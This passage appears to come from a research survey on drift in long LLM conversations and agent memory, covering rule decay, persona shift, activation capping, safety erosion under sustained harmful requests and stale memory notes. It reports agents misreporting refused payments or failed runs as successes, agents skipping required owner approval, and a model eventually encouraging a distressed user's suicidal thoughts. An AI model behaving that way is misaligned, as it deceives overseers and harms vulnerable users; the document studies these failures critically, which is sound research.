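A follow-up with six models and conversations of up to 50 turns avoids some of these problems, because a program checked the rule directly. At turn 50, the models broke the rule in seven of 72 cases, only three more than at turn 12, and could recite it in all seven. In five of the seven, the rule required the model to count something in its own answer. Models may find this hard however long the conversation is, so these five cases are weak evidence of drift.

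These results do show that a model's correct recital of a rule is poor evidence that it follows the rule. In one of Zhu and Yuan's examples, the user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product costing more than $50. Eight turns later, it recommended headphones for $349 and stated the price in the same sentence. The attention explanation could still account for such cases, because a question about the rules directs the model's attention to them and an ordinary request does not.

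### Does drift level off?

People often assume that drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level. At each turn, they give the same conversation to a test model and to GPT-4.1, which serves as the reference. D(t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next tokens. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They propose that

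D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where g is the systematic change at a given level of drift, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder.

Leave out the random variation and reminders, and suppose that g(D) = 0.1 − 0.2D. Then

D(t+1) = 0.8 D(t) + 0.1

Starting from zero, drift rises to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and eventually settles at 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. If a reminder at every turn cuts the added term from 0.1 to 0.06, drift settles at 0.3 instead. If a single reminder lowers drift from 0.5 to 0.3, drift then rises to 0.34 and 0.372 and continues back towards 0.5.

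To test the idea, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change in D from one turn to the next. They interpret a negative b as a force that pulls drift back to its stable level. In the simplified case, b is −0.2. Their six fitted values range from −0.96 to −2.44, and three are within 0.05 of −1. But b would also be about −1 if D varied randomly around a fixed average, independently at each turn, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. If taken literally, a b of −2.44 would produce swings that grow at every turn. The best-controlled task had only eight turns, so each conversation provided at most seven changes to fit.

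Another weakness of the measure is that a flat D may reflect a constant difference in style, since two models can pursue the same goal in different words. In simulated customer-service conversations, where the test models played the customer, D stayed in a narrow band from early to late turns and sometimes fell. D could follow this pattern whether drift had levelled off or never begun.

Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of those conversations lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in the three models tested, and an LLM judge rated their replies as better aligned with the goal. In the fitted equations, however, these reminders lowered the stable level for Llama 3.1 8B (from 20.4 to 17.6) but raised it for the 70B version (from 14.8 to 15.7), an increase the theory does not predict.

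Drift that kept rising at the same rate through hundreds of turns would contradict the model, as would two runs that started at different levels of drift and never converged under the same conditions. Menon and colleagues found tentative evidence of the second pattern. Qwen3-235B stayed near zero drift when it continued from its own history, but moved further from the goal when it was given a history that had already drifted. They used a different measure of drift and ran only ten further steps, so a longer test might still show convergence. Evidence on the first pattern is mixed. In a pilot by Zhu and Yuan, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, but in their six-model follow-up it followed its rules equally often at both points.

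Drift can still do harm after it levels off. If an invoice agent settled into skipping the owner's approval for one in ten large payments, it would keep making unapproved payments indefinitely.

### Reminders, lists and gates

A harness can repeat a rule, keep a list of everything currently in force, or block actions that break the rule. Repeating the rule is simplest and often works. When Zhu and Yuan restated the rule after a failure, the models they tested recovered fully in 53% to 100% of cases, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest.

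A list of requirements needs updating as the task changes. IntentFlux describes StateForge, in which a second model updates a list of active requirements after each user message and removes conclusions that depended on withdrawn requirements. The harness places the list just before the newest message. This raised Qwen3.5-122B's mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. An ordinary recap that used as many model calls and tokens did about as well, so the benefit may come from restating the task in any form. Summarising or compacting the conversation without tracking what still applied gave scores of 0.354 and 0.392, respectively.

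An outdated list can be worse than no list. When Zhu and Yuan gave models a list that still contained a rule the user had changed or cancelled, the models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases. They followed it once when given only the conversation, and never when given an updated list.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared ways of giving an agent the state of its task. The agent ran a purchasing project over 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them redone. An episode counted as a success only if the agent carried out every permitted step exactly once, repeated a step only on request and did nothing it shouldn't. With ten steps in the project, the success rates were:

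| What the harness provides | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with thinking | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist at every turn | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| A direct instruction about the current request | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The checklist was always correct, but it helped less than one might expect. In one episode, Qwen3-235B repeated a step right after noting that the checklist marked it as done. With thinking switched on, the differences between neighbouring rows in the table were small enough to be due to chance.

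The gate's 98% score reflects the quality of its records more than the agent's judgement. A simple program that attempted every requested step, with no memory, would score at least 99% behind the same gate. The gate blocks forbidden actions but can't make an agent carry out a step it has skipped.

The placement of reminders also affected how often the model repeated steps. At points where Qwen3-235B might repeat a finished step, it did so in 21% of samples. Adding the checklist to the user's latest message cut this to 10%, but adding it to the system prompt left it at 21%. A direct instruction not to repeat the step cut the rate to 1% in the user's message and 9% in the system prompt. This is consistent with distant text losing influence, though the difference between user and system roles could also contribute.

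Both the gate and the direct instructions depend on a component that matches each request to a step. When another model reworded the requests, the component still matched about 98% of them correctly, but one wrong match is enough to fail a long episode. Success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone. It did not fall in runs without the component.

The gate helped on one existing benchmark and hurt on another. It raised Qwen3-235B's success on airline customer-service tasks from 39% to 54% by blocking bookings and changes that broke the airline's policy. PM-Bench tests whether an agent recognises when to carry out a deferred request, which requires interpreting ordinary text. On this benchmark, Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the plain record, 0.72 with a checklist and 0.55 with a gate that enforced the component's judgement. The gate blocked about 22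 of the agent's choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

### Enforcing the 500-euro rule

A gate can enforce the spending limit, because the harness can compare the amount in a payment request with 500. The exception, which lets the agent pay more if the owner agrees, is harder to enforce because the gate needs a reliable record of approvals, and the agent's statement that the owner agreed is not enough. The harness could send the owner the supplier's name and the amount, and record an approval only when the owner replies to that message. If the owner writes "yes, go ahead" during a conversation about three invoices, a model has to work out which one the owner means, and the gate will enforce any mistake the model makes.

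The gate also has to report a refused payment to the agent immediately. In the purchasing project, Qwen3.6-35B's replies described the work as done in 70 of 86 refused attempts. When the harness reported the refusal in the same turn, the replies made this mistake in none of 89 attempts. If the agent wrongly reports that it has paid a 700-euro invoice, the owner won't know that the supplier is still waiting for the money.

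If the owner raises the limit to 1,000 euros, somebody has to change it in both the system prompt and the gate. If the gate still has the old limit, it will keep refusing payments that the agent is now allowed to make.

Tuesday's instruction to hold anything from the printer "until I've spoken to them" is hard to enforce automatically. The harness can identify the printer's invoices, but it can't observe the owner's phone calls, and a model that guessed from later messages whether they had spoken could block a legitimate payment or release one too early. Until the owner cancels the instruction, the harness could instead show it beside each new invoice from the printer.

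## How persona and stated values shift in long conversations

An agent's tone and opinions can also change over a long conversation, and no spending gate would catch this. People often call every such change "drift".

Suppose the invoice agent and its owner exchange messages all day. If the agent starts out formal and by evening jokes and claims to enjoy the work, its manner has changed. If in the morning it put the firm's cash balance ahead of paying small suppliers early, and by evening it argues the reverse, its expressed values have changed. If it agrees to backdate an invoice after refusing to at nine o'clock, its conduct has become less safe. The change in values would be reasonable, though, if the owner had explained that the small suppliers can't pay their staff until the firm pays them, and the agent had revised its priorities for that reason.

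An agent can adopt a joking tone and still refuse to backdate an invoice, so studying its manner reveals little about whether it behaves safely. Comparing only an agent's positions before and after a conversation can't distinguish a change of values from a reasonable change of mind. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give a model good and bad arguments for the same view and check whether only the good ones persuade it, which none of the studies below does.

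### The Assistant Axis

A language model can play many characters, and developers train it to play a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's hidden states that shows how closely the model is playing that character. They studied the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They first listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. An LLM judge removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the remaining answers to get one vector per role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

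v = (average for the default assistant) − (average across the roles)

A new response's position on the axis is the dot product h · v, where h is the hidden state for that response. The lower the value, the further the model has moved from its usual character.

The averages of any two sets of answers will differ somewhat, so the axis could have been trivial. The researchers therefore also looked for the direction along which the roles varied most, leaving out the default assistant. Roles like reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles like bard and ghost were at the other. In the middle layer of each model, this direction was less than 45 degrees from the Assistant Axis, whereas two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost at right angles.

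When the researchers pushed the models' hidden states away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be someone else. Qwen, prompted to act as a debugger, normally gave its real name, but after this change it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Pushing the hidden states towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a harmful character.

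### Which conversations move a model

The researchers then tested whether models move along the axis in four kinds of ordinary conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks with a user in distress, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Another LLM played the user, and the model under test had no system prompt.

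All three models moved only slightly from the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, and much further in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. None of the simulated users was trying to break the models' safety training.

The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position after it, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away from it.

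If that conclusion is right, a model should return to its usual character as soon as the user asks for a checklist. But the last message is also evidence of what kind of conversation it comes from. A message about someone's hands trembling at a pottery class probably comes from a therapy-like conversation, and the model's position is low throughout such conversations. The prediction might therefore reflect the whole conversation as much as its last message. Sending the same message after different conversation histories would separate the two effects.

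Lu and colleagues separately measured how a model's position on the axis, which describes its manner, relates to safe conduct. They had models play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. Models gave harmful answers more often when the role was further from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for at most about 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

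### Limiting movement along the axis

To hold a model near its usual character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position, τ, and corrected the hidden state whenever it fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If τ is 5 and the model's position is 3, the bracket is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the rule changes nothing. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping, although here it sets a minimum.

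They applied the correction at every token, in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. With the best settings, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play a harmful character. Their scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Those scores are useful because the floor was close to the default assistant's average position, so the correction probably alters many ordinary answers too.

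The 60% reduction was measured on single prompts written to break the models' safety training, not on long conversations. Without capping, these prompts worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave at least a quarter of them working. Lu and colleagues also chose the capping settings using results from these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate the benefit.

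The evidence for long conversations comes from case studies. In one, Llama moved steadily away from the assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced the harm. The method can therefore work in a long conversation, but a few selected cases aren't enough to estimate how often it would.

### Long coding sessions

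Conversations of 15 turns are short compared with coding agent sessions. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real Claude Code and Codex sessions from 29 donors. The session they studied most closely had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

They stopped this session at 12 points, gave a model the preceding text and asked it an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. They then discarded the answer, so the questions could not influence later ones. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the cautious manner of a standard assistant. For comparison, the same model answered after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure:

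drift gap = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real session)

In one example, a model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the session. This change of manner is fairly harmless. The rubric counts any stated preference as a departure from the assistant persona, but that doesn't show whether the model has become less safe.

Of the 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30, a tenth of the scale. Among the models measured at all 12 points, the gaps ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1's gap was close to zero, so models from the same company can differ widely. Reasoning models were no more or less prone to drift than others.

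However, Claude wrote the session's agent messages, and most of the 23 models come from other companies. Each model read another model's work presented as its own. A large gap for one of these models shows that it picks up Claude's manner from a transcript, but it might behave differently after a session of its own. Ding and colleagues note that nobody has tested this for all 23 models.

The next tests covered all 57 sessions, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5. The average gap was 0.165 with the main judge, but some other judges found a gap in the opposite direction. The size of the drift is therefore uncertain, though the judges agreed more on which models drifted most. In a later extension to newer models, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

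Drift was already present at the first point tested in each session and declined slightly after that. Compaction made little difference, with an average change of −0.03 across 169 compactions. If manner depended on the length of the history, compaction should have reduced the drift.

An anchor text of about 78 tokens, inserted before the question, brought nearly all the models back to the top of the scale. It included a reminder that the model was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, which nearly answers a question about favourites, so the high scores are unsurprising. Repeating the original instruction text worked equally well. On tests of output format, the anchor did no better than a placebo with the same structure but no mention of the assistant's character. Ding and colleagues conclude that the anchor acts as a general reset rather than a specific cure for drift.

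The effect of reading the session depended on the task. When asked for a single command with no introduction, the Claude models often broke the format after reading the session, and several other models wrote much longer answers. But when models had to continue the same coding task, the real session helped them fill in tool calls correctly, because it contained the file names and errors they needed. Wiping the history would remove that information as well as the manner the models had picked up from the session.

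### Safe answers under sustained pressure

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured safe conduct directly. Three open-weight models each faced two harmful requests from a simulated user who persisted throughout the conversation. The longest conversations contained 51 replies from the model. A separate classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe, with these results:

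| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, request A | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, request B | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, request A | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, request B | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, request A | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, request B | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two thirds and three quarters of each fall had happened by the sixth reply. A six-reply test would therefore have found most of the problem that a one-reply test would have missed.

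Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length itself caused the fall, because the number of turns, the user's repeated requests and the model's own earlier replies all increased together. They found that the classifier rated the user's messages as safer later in the conversations, while the model's replies continued to get worse. This suggests that the earlier conversation matters as well as the latest message, but the classifier may miss a user's harmful aim when a follow-up looks harmless. The study used only two requests and one classifier, so it shows that a large decline is possible but does not show how common it is.

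OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT in August 2025. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported the company's statement that ChatGPT's safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes OpenAI's explanation that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. In OpenAI's example, the model correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards. Because the model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, "degrade" here means that the training has less effect on the answers.

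OpenAI has since changed the model and the product. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes reminders to take breaks during long sessions and the rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI also estimates there that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected because they were likely to cause failures. It later announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

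OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports training the model to connect a request with earlier signs of danger. In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

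This training makes the model give more weight to earlier messages. An ordinary question about medicine may need a cautious answer if the user mentioned suicide an hour earlier, and a model whose context had been wiped would not have that information. OpenAI also carries safety context between conversations in short summaries, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns.

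### Agents that never had their assigned values

A model whose values look wrong at the end of a conversation may not have drifted. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested this with about 1,200 simulated people based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. They discussed subjects such as pensions and automation in pairs, averaging about six conversations each. After every conversation, the harness saved a summary for the next one.

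An LLM judge compared the values each agent expressed in its first two conversations with those in its whole history. On the strict measure, which counts a balanced position as a mismatch for an agent assigned to one side, 1.9% of agents drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with the small Gemma-4-E4B. Far more agents failed to express their assigned values from the start. On the same measure, only 44.2% of agents with GPT-4o, 44.6% with Gemini and 32.1% with Gemma expressed those values in their first two conversations.

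Few agents moved after their first two conversations, so most of the difference between their assigned and final values must have been there from the start. The researchers had assigned 10.3% of agents to the combination of traditional and survival values, but by the end the judge placed 18.4% of GPT-4o's agents and 39.2% of Gemma's there. To someone who checked only the final positions, this difference would have looked like large drift.

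The drift rates may be too low, though. The whole history includes the first two conversations, about a third of the total, so part of the comparison is between those conversations and themselves. The agents also started each conversation from a summary instead of the full text, and conversations averaged fewer than ten turns. An agent in one unbroken exchange might drift further.

Some of the agents that did change their expressed values may have had good reason to. The agents were prompted to consider the other person's values, and each saved record included whether the agent intended to revise its own. The study measures expressed values but does not evaluate the arguments behind a change.

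The initial mismatch between assigned and expressed values depended partly on the rest of the prompt. Agents told to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of failing to express their assigned values. In a smaller test, leaving out details such as age and occupation raised GPT-4o's success rate from 44.2% to 71%. A long description of a person may therefore make an agent less likely to express the values it is meant to convey.

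### When the user and the model pull in different directions

In *Model vs. User* (2026), Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues also studied expressed values, but over ten turns of a single conversation. They used two pairs of competing values: self-direction against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. They regard all four values as legitimate, so a shift in either direction is not a safety failure.

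A linear probe estimated from the model's hidden states how strongly each reply expressed each value. If z(a) and z(b) are the probe's scores for the two competing values after standardising them, then

alignment at turn t = z(a) − z(b)

A positive number means the reply leans towards a. Without pressure, Qwen3-14B and two Llama 3.1 models generally leaned towards universalism and self-direction.

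When only the simulated user pushed for a value, the models usually moved towards it. This turned the average from universalism to power, but not from self-direction to security, where the models' own preference was stronger. The researchers then steered the model towards one value, either with a system prompt or by altering its hidden states, while the user pushed for the other. The average stayed on the side the model had originally favoured in 39 of 48 cases, whether the user or the steering pushed that way.

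Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias decides which side prevails. The 39 cases also fit a simpler explanation, in which the bias only sets the model's starting point. If two opposing pushes of similar strength cancel out, the model stays where it started, on the favoured side.

Other results suggest that something actively pulls the model back towards its original preference. In one test, both the system prompt and the user pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards power. It moved that way for three or four turns, then reversed, and by turn 7 it leaned towards universalism again. Because both pushes were in the same direction, the reversal can't be explained by the model yielding to the user or by opposing pushes cancelling out. The probe is only moderately accurate, and nobody checked its scores against human judgements of the conversations, so the reversal needs confirmation by another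 method.

Altering the hidden states kept the chosen value more stable than a prompt did, but steering in some directions turned the replies into repetitive text. Capping did not do this in the tests by Lu and colleagues, perhaps because it moved the models towards their default character.

### Yielding, imitation and the pull of a default character

Yielding to the user is the explanation that best fits the results on values and safe conduct. Models moved towards the values users pushed for, and gave more unsafe answers when users persisted with harmful requests. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which may reward agreement. But yielding can't explain the change of manner in coding sessions, because those users wanted working code and didn't care whether the model had a favourite language.

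Imitation explains the coding sessions better. Ding and colleagues found that real sessions changed the models' manner even when the text was shuffled or unrelated to the task, whereas meaningless filler did not. Claude Code sessions also changed Sonnet 5's manner about twice as much as Codex sessions. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found when models kept running totals, where wrong answers in the history led to more wrong answers. But errors accumulated in that task, while manner shifted early and then stayed about the same. A few pages of informal text may be enough to set the tone, so that later pages add little.

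A model may also become less safe over a conversation partly because it imitates its own earlier replies. After it has partly complied with an unsafe request, its history contains an example of compliance. Replacing its unsafe replies with refusals, while keeping the user's messages unchanged, would test this. If the next answer became safer, the model's own replies would be part of the cause.

The remaining explanation is that models are drawn back to a default character. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. They converted each reply into a vector that reflects its content and style, and found that each model's final replies tended to fall in a region distinct from those of other models. An attractor, in physics and mathematics, is a state that a system settles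 into from many starting points.

One of their measures does not support this conclusion. For each model, they divided the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own replies. All eight scores were above one, which Ko and Geiping take as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups A and B is

spread of A + spread of B + (distance between their centres)²

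This can never be smaller than the spread of A, so the score can't fall below 1. Two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The better evidence is that repeated debates ended in similar regions, and that the models still separated when the researchers removed the supporter and opponent roles.

When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and shifted its partners towards its style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A model's style can therefore depend on its partner as well as its own defaults.

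Conversations can drift toward attractors other than the helpful assistant. Ko and Geiping report Anthropic's finding that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what it receives. If every reply strengthened a tendency by 10%, the tendency would be almost seven times as strong after 20 replies. A human user normally interrupts this process by asking for something else.

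Models also drift from characters other than the assistant. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. The models gradually showed fewer of the assigned symptoms. They may have been returning to the default assistant, or the system prompt may have been losing influence, as Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed for instructions in general.

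Sending the full persona again reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and sending a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The drift that remained is only weak evidence of a cause other than distance from the persona text, because each message stayed in the context for only one reply and the persona text was soon distant again. It made no clear difference whether the harness sent these messages on a fixed schedule or only when it detected drift.

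Drift fell by 87% when the agent received an instruction about the specific behaviours that had weakened. A separate model wrote these instructions after seeing the agent's scores on 18 symptoms, and Leins and colleagues used the same 18 scores to measure the result. Some of the reduction may therefore come from instructions tailored to the test, as with the anchor text that told coding models they had no preferences. A fairer trial would score the corrected conversations on behaviours the instructions never mentioned.

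## What memory kept outside the model repairs and what it passes on

When a run ends, the harness usually discards the context. This removes failed calls, loops and habits picked up during the run, but also useful knowledge, such as the date format the bank requires. Valente's Ark keeps its record of tool calls only while it runs, so each execution starts with an empty record. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the problem with a debugging assistant that spends Monday retrying the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

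Some harnesses therefore save information between sessions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, lists five that do, including Codex and Aider, and five that save nothing, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. Four of the five without memory exist only to run benchmarks, where each task is independent of the others.

### One cycle of memory

Suppose that on Monday the bank rejects a payment the invoice agent dated 03/11/2026, then accepts it with the date 2026-11-03. Before the session closes, the harness prompts the model to note anything worth keeping. The model writes "Bank payment tool: put the year first", and the harness saves the note in a store, such as a text file or database. On Thursday the owner asks for another payment. The harness finds the note in the store and adds it to the new context, and the model gets the date right the first time.

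Let M(k) be the contents of the store before session k, and q(k) the owner's request. The session begins with

C(1) = system prompt + tool list + R(q(k), M(k)) + q(k)

where R selects the notes that look relevant. After the session, the harness updates the store:

M(k+1) = U(M(k), C(T))

C(T) is the final context, and U is the procedure that writes, merges or deletes notes. The model's action probabilities, π(a | C), are the same function in every session, so if somebody deleted the note on Wednesday, the model would be no better at dates on Thursday than it was on Monday.

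Many systems choose notes by similarity. They convert the request and each note into vectors, e(q) and e(m), and rank the notes by

similarity = e(q) · e(m) / (|e(q)| |e(m)|)

This measures how close two texts are in meaning, not whether one is useful to the other. "Settle the printer's bill" has little in common with a note about date formats, so a search at the start of the session might miss the note. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TA-Mem*, let the model search repeatedly, by name or keyword as well as by similarity. They also store the original messages with each note so the model can compare them. On questions about long conversations, their system used about 3,800 tokens per question, compared with 16,900 for the benchmark's own method, and scored higher on all four question types.

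A retrieved note reaches the model as tokens, like everything else in the context. Some harnesses put notes in the system prompt, which models are trained to trust most. If an agent copies a claim from a supplier's email into a note on Monday, the claim could therefore seem more authoritative when the note is retrieved on Thursday than it did in the email.

### Mistakes that recur from one session to the next

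*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) was an early method for learning from failure without changing the model's weights. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the harness adds it to the context for the next attempt. The method needs a signal that the attempt failed, such as a failed software test. The model's account may also be wrong.

Researchers need a fair comparison to measure whether notes prevent repeated mistakes. *VibeMemBench* (2026) pairs runs that have the same task, agent, tools and budget and differ only in memory. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) counts a mistake as a recurrence only if the agent's history made it avoidable.

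The clearest effect comes from a test in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) of whether an agent followed a decision from an earlier session. Claude Opus 4.8 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 both repeated the earlier mistake every time without a record of the decision, and never with one. Missing memory should produce this pattern, since a stronger model is no better at guessing a decision it has never read. However, with only five runs, zero repeated mistakes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43%.

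Lessons are less reliable when there are many of them and each has to apply to a new task. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent that added lessons to a "playbook" as it worked through 500 tasks. It failed 142 of them, and 115 of those failures (81%) closely resembled at least one later failure in the descriptions of the errors and their causes. These mistakes are therefore related rather than identical. The study had no run without the playbook, so the lessons may have prevented other failures. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) compared runs with and without stored experience, and found that stored experience moderately reduced one type of error in Qwen3-8B, the omission of a necessary step.

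Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared several kinds of memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent built up its memory over ten rounds of training tasks and then attempted new tasks with the memory frozen. The success rates below are averages over three models and three sets of tasks:

| What the agent has from earlier tasks | New tasks solved |
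|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Reflexion's accounts of failures | 52.9% |
| General rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Both rules and records | 49.3% |
| Records, plus temporary advice written for the current task | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory in the table helped on average, but in some cases it made performance much worse. With ExpeL, another method that stores general insights, Llama 4 Scout solved 7.2% of household tasks, compared with 29.3% with no memory.

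Real software faults leave less room for improvement. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and Yale, built a memory system called REM. In *REM*, they tested it on 99 faults for which a related, already solved fault was available. They condensed each solved case into a document of about 270 tokens, covering where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it tested the fix. The harness gave the agent this document at the start. If the agent then failed a test, the harness added the details of the old fix and removed them after one use.

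With REM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 27.6% of the faults, compared with 24.9% without memory, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.22). Cost per task fell by 17%. Giving the agent the full transcript of the related case raised the cost by about 70% and didn't help it fix more faults. Even with the right transcript, the agent mentioned only 27% of the file and function names in it, compared with 69% of those in REM's short document. When the agent receives the information may also matter. *MemArbiter* (2026) adjusts what the agent reads after a failure, and within single episodes its rate of repeated failed actions was 20.4 percentage points lower than that of a simpler retrieval method.

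Small gains like REM's are hard to confirm because agents are inconsistent. When *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) ran a small coding agent twice on the same tasks under identical conditions, 19% of the outcomes changed. The study tested reminding the agent, during a run, of its last finding. The agent solved 47 of 98 tasks with the reminder and 48 without, but the test could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more.

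### Lessons that were wrong from the start

Suppose the bank's system is down one Friday, and the invoice agent writes a note that the bank rejects payments on Fridays. From then on it pays only on other days, and those payments succeed. The owner deletes the note. But the next time the model summarises its records, it finds a failure on a Friday and successes only on other days, and it may write the same rule again.

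Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. A bad rule affects what the agent does, the store keeps a record of those actions, and the model derives the rule again from the record. Their remedy, the last row of the table, is to keep the records but discard the advice after each task. They compared this directly with saving the advice for later use:

| Model and tasks | Advice discarded | Advice saved |
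|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding was better in all four cases, and the weaker model gained more. Saved advice can therefore do harm, but not necessarily by reproducing errors, since old advice may be irrelevant to the new task. Wang and colleagues did find that flawed new rules were associated with earlier flawed ones. But they identified flawed rules by the success of the tasks that followed, so a run of hard tasks could make both old and new rules look bad.

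An agent can also store a failure as a success. In *From Language to Action* (2026), LLM agents controlling a robot saved up to three earlier attempts and labelled each as a success or failure based on what they believed had happened. The effect on later success was inconclusive, and the researchers suspect false labels were to blame. The invoice agent could avoid some of these errors by taking the label from the bank's records.

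Software developers can return a program to an earlier version when a change turns out badly. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that coding agents work on files protected this way, but that their own memory isn't. Restoring an earlier version of the memory would remove the Friday rule and the records it influenced, but also everything useful the agent had saved since.

### Notes that no longer match the world

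A note can also be right when the agent writes it and wrong later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models tasks that used a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, the agent had to list participants under "attendees" in one version of the calendar and under "guests" in the other. An agent completed a task on one version, then did a similar task on the same version or the other. If it was switched to the other version and still sent requests in the old form, the service accepted them without an error and ignored the part it didn't recognise.

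| Agent's earlier experience | Success when the documentation omits what a value means | Success when the documentation is complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| With the current version | 100% | 100% |
| With the other version | 23% | 26–49% |

Agents with outdated experience did much worse than agents with none, which shows that the earlier experience caused the failures. They often wrote "attendees" even when the tool's description listed "guests". Agents with experience, whether current or outdated, searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. With complete documentation, outdated experience led to failure in 348 runs, and agents reported success in 347 of them.

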